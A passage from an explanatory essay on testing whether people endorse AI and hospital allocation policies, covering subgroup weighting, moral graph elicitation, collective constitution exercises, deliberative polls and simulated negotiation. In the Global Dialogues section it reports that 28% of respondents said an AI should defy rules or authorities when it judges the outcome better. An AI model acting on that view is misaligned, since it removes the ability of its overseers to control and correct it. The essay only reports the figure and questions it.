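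Lasting acceptance doesn't prove that a person has good reasons for accepting the policy, because someone who believed a false claim about transplants may go on believing it. At the retest, the researcher can ask respondents to explain the policy, give the strongest objection to it and say why they accept it anyway. Someone who can answer the objection gives the policy much stronger support than someone who remembers only that the explanation was convincing. If the arguments contained a factual error, the researcher has to correct it and ask again.

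Participants also drop out between sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 1,227 people passed all the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, even though sessions were at most three days apart. A retest after a month could lose even more. People who return may be more interested in the subject or more confident in their views, so the researcher should recruit several times as many people as the final analysis needs and compare the first answers of those who returned with the first answers of those who didn't.

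## Testing endorsement among people who disagree

Most people may endorse a policy on reflection while most of one group rejects it. Suppose 70% of the adults in a region have children, and 90% of them endorse the kidney policy that counts each dependant as six extra years of life. Only 30% of the adults without children endorse it. The total is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%, even though people without children reject the policy by more than two to one. Researchers should publish the endorsement rate and the number of people asked in each group next to the total.

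### Choosing whom to ask

The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the answers, because anyone can go through a finished dataset and find some group that rejects the policy. The most useful groups are usually those that gain or lose under the policy, such as parents, people without children and patients on dialysis. Age and sex are easier to record but may have little to do with the disagreement. If an unexpected group seems to reject the policy, the researcher can recruit new members of that group and ask them too.

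Researchers need to recruit extra people from small groups, because a random sample of 500 adults will probably include one dialysis patient or none. If they recruit 150 dialysis patients separately and 30% endorse the policy, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, whose AI law was under discussion. With 52 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 14 points.

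The researcher then has to weight each group's answers by its share of the population. If the researcher asks 250 parents and 250 people without children, the plain average of their answers is 60%, and weighting brings it back to 72%.

### Deciding how much support is enough

Suppose a rival policy adds three years for having any dependants, however many there are:

| Policy | Parents (70%) | No children (30%) | Everyone |
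|---|---|---|---|
| Six years per dependant | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Three years for any dependants | 65% | 60% | 64% |

If the hospitals go by majority support, both policies pass and the six-year policy wins. Majority rule counts everyone's acceptance equally, however much each person stands to lose. That is easier to defend when people who lose on one question can expect to win on another. But under the six-year policy, people without children are at a disadvantage every time they compete with a parent.

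The hospitals could instead require at least 50% support in every group, in which case only the three-year policy passes. This rule assumes that a policy must be acceptable to each group and that the researcher has picked the right groups. It also gives every group a veto, which a prejudiced group could use to block a fair policy. If no policy passes, the existing one stays in place, whether or not anyone endorses it.

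Using the lowest endorsement rate across groups also requires large samples. Suppose 60% of every group truly endorses a policy, and the researcher asks 25 people in each of 20 groups. Each sample has about a 15% chance of having an endorsement rate below 50%, so the chance that at least one does is about 96%.

A veil of ignorance doesn't settle which rule is fairer. *Justice After Identity* contrasts Rawls with the economist John Harsanyi, who also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, which leads to utilitarianism, while Rawls's choosers protect the worst off. Neither of them applied his argument to acceptance of a policy, but if we do, Harsanyi's chooser would prefer a 72% chance of accepting the policy to a 64% chance. Someone reasoning like Rawls would look at the least satisfied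 group and prefer 60% acceptance to 30%.

The hospitals can sometimes avoid the choice by letting the policy vary by patient. Their chatbot could ask patients in advance how they want to receive bad news, then tell some immediately and others only once a relative is present. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 participants in the United States and India generally preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted the agents to ask users instead of guessing from location or language.

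This approach assumes that the person whose preference sets the policy is also the person it affects. If Maria's son chooses the settings, the assistant will follow his values when it answers her. A kidney allocation policy also cannot vary by user, because two patients who prefer different rules still need the same kidney.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to build a policy from values that people on different sides could recognise as wise, rather than count votes on finished policies. They define a value as what a person pays attention to when choosing, if paying attention to it is part of living well and not just a means to something else. For someone choosing a restaurant where they'll meet an old friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, unlike whether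 it is open.

Their method, moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot. In the trial, the choices were a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters had at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks about a time they acted on it, or about someone they admire.
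3. GPT-4 summarises the answers on a "values card", which lists what to pay attention to. The participant can edit it.
4. GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other. It then writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other.
5. Other participants read the story and say whether the person became wiser.
6. If a majority says yes, a program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.
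7. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, scores the values. A value gains more from an arrow if the value at the other end also scores highly.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants finished with a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly.

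These figures are high for such divisive questions, but they measure acceptance of the graph and the process that produced it. Nobody had seen how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that full legitimacy would depend on this. Objections could also be concentrated in one group without the totals showing it. The 11% who didn't call their value's position fair come to about 55 people. If they all belonged to one group of 100, most of that group would not have called the position fair.

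The graph contained only one small cycle, in which a chain of arrows leads from a value back to itself. This is weak evidence that people's judgements are consistent, because 85 values make 3,570 pairs and the arrows link fewer than 3% of them. The researchers also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which arose about 4% of the time. These may be the cases where a hospital most needs guidance.

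The stories are a larger problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have responded more to the story than to the values. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this risk. A researcher could test for it by having the model write an equally good story about someone making the opposite change, then showing each story to a random half of the participants. If most readers of both stories say that the person became wiser, the researcher should remove the arrow from the graph.

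One result suggests the method can pick up experience that a simple vote would miss. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, a participant said she had had one or considered it. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank scores as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is one value on one question, so a larger trial could easily turn out differently.

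A value can also be wise without determining what the assistant should do. A nurse might start with "be honest" and Maria's son with "protect her", and both might agree that it is wiser to pay attention to what Maria wants to know tonight. The assistant would still have to decide whether to tell her about the scan.

### Comparing the public with a written policy

AI companies have also asked the public about the documents that guide their models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography.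 According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the organisers condensed the results into 75 principles and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. A company can therefore train a usable model on principles from the public, but the participants might still reject the model's answers, since they had voted on general rules and not on cases.

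OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that started from cases instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written policy for its models.

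People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the policy, which may differ from what the policy's writers meant. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. As with inferred principles, the baseline is the same model without the policy text. If people agreed with that baseline's rankings 78% of the time, the policy would explain very little of the agreement.

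OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model separately drafted its own and tested which ones brought the rankings closer to people's. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) mentions updated guidelines on generating political content.

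One reason for caution was that participants had judged each request separately. Someone may see no harm in a chatbot writing one persuasive political message but object to it writing a million, and a question about one message won't reveal that objection.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so the study doesn't show whether they endorse the changes made on their behalf. The study also focused on preferences that people shared and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI could address both gaps by showing the same participants the new wording and its effect on a few disputed requests, then reporting their answers by group. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

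### When everyone accepts the wording

A policy that rules nothing out can easily win everyone's support. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the Anthropic exercise for this, noting that one of the rules with shared support was "The AI should always do the right thing", which people can all vote for even if they disagree about every actual case.

Suppose 95% of people accept the policy "Be honest and compassionate with patients". The researcher can show the policy to 100 new readers, describe Maria's case and ask which option the policy requires. If 52 say it requires telling her and 48 say it requires waiting, the 95% acceptance rate isn't evidence that people support either choice. Readers should answer based on the policy, not their own preferences, because otherwise the test measures their own views.

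A clear policy can also lose support once people see the details. Global Dialogues is a series of international surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants said an AI should go against rules or the authorities when it concludes that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Some of them may have been thinking of an ambulance running a red light and others of an AI overruling a court. A builder can't tell from the answer which of these they would accept.

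The researcher should therefore ask the same people about both principles and cases. If 90% accept a principle but only 55% accept what it requires in a typical case, the researcher should report the 55% and find out what people objected to. They may want an exception, which the builder can write into the policy and test on new cases.

### What deliberation adds

A survey records what people think, given what they already know. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questions before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. A control group answers the questions both times but doesn't join the discussions. The discussions let people who disagree hear one another's reasons, which they can't do when each person reflects alone.

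*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about AI chatbots that Meta and Stanford University held over a weekend in October 2023. The poll had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in the control groups. Participants deliberated separately in each country and considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each one.

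One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. Support fell in all four countries, as these average ratings show (a higher rating means more support):

| Country | Before | After | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.46 (not statistically significant) |
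| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.60 |

American participants' average rating fell by 0.97, but their control group's fell by about 0.37 without any discussion, so only the remaining drop of about 0.60 is evidence that the event changed people's minds. In Germany, chance could explain the whole difference between participants and the control group.

Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control groups on 36 questions in each of the four countries, and 30 of these 144 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about seven. It is also useful to know when an opinion stays the same after a weekend of counterarguments, because a builder can rely on it more than on a first answer.

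The details of a proposal often affected support more than the deliberation did. After deliberation, 34% of Americans favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling users, 75% favoured it if users were told, and 78% favoured it if users could also see and delete their history. A single question about whether chatbots should use past conversations would not have shown this difference.

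As with the verdicts on kidney cases, an average can't show who changed their mind. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish deliberation that shifts everyone's views in the same way from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. Suppose average support for a kidney policy rises by one point. If every person's rating rose by one point, the people who liked the policy least still do, and they may still reject it. If some opponents now support it and some supporters now oppose it, the division between groups may have weakened.

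The people who give up a weekend to discuss AI may not be typical. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people for the Meta poll. A third were interested in taking part, and about 9% of those interviewed did. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an interest in AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of participants had used it or a similar chatbot, probably a higher share than in the general population.

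The control groups don't solve this problem, because their members had also said they were interested in taking part. Comparing them with the participants shows how deliberation changes the views of willing people, but not whether unwilling people would react the same way. An organiser can at least ask everyone the main policy questions in the recruitment interview. If those who later take part answered differently from those who don't, the participants' final endorsement rate is a poor estimate for the whole population.

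More companies have since joined such exercises. The 2025 forum in the United States and India involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced a broader one for 2026. Participants in 2025 were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. A builder would need to test this safeguard on cases too, since a patient who is asked to approve forty actions a day may stop reading the requests.

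### Agreement between simulated people

Deliberation among people is slow and expensive, which is a reason to simulate it. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. Another model wrote 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether a young parent or an elderly scientist should get a hospital's last ventilator. The two copies took on opposing personas, such as one that always follows protocol and one that prefers to improvise, and had up to seven turns each to agree on a solution.

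A third model, GPT-4o mini, decided whether the copies had agreed and scored the result from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the copies failed to agree, they scored zero. Training, which used no human-labelled data, then made the kinds of dialogue that earned high scores more likely.

The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts between personas, which could be useful in a mediator. But its agreements are not evidence that people would endorse the solutions, and the training method gives reasons to doubt that they would. Both sides came from the same model, so they probably shared assumptions that real opponents would dispute. They also had nothing to lose, whereas the parent's family would have to live with the decision about the ventilator.

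The training also gave disagreement a score of zero, even when it was the honest result of careful deliberation. The model therefore had a reason to give way even when its persona's objection was sound. To save memory, the researchers also based each reply on only the two most recent turns, so an objection from the start of the conversation could be lost before anyone answered it.

AI systems can also deliberate on behalf of particular people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls this AI-delegated deliberation and presents it as a way around the limits of human time and attention. Each agent represents a real person rather than an invented persona, and that person can say whether the agent represented them properly and whether they accept the outcome. Until they answer, the agent's agreement is only a prediction that they would agree.

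Researchers can test such predictions by giving the same twenty kidney cases to groups of people and to simulated groups with matching members, then comparing the groups' conclusions and the share of each group that rejects them. If 70% of simulated people without children accept the six-year policy but only 30% of real ones do, the simulation understates disagreement that the hospitals need to know about. Even an accurate simulation is best used to find compromises that the hospitals can then test with real parents, people without children and patients on dialysis.
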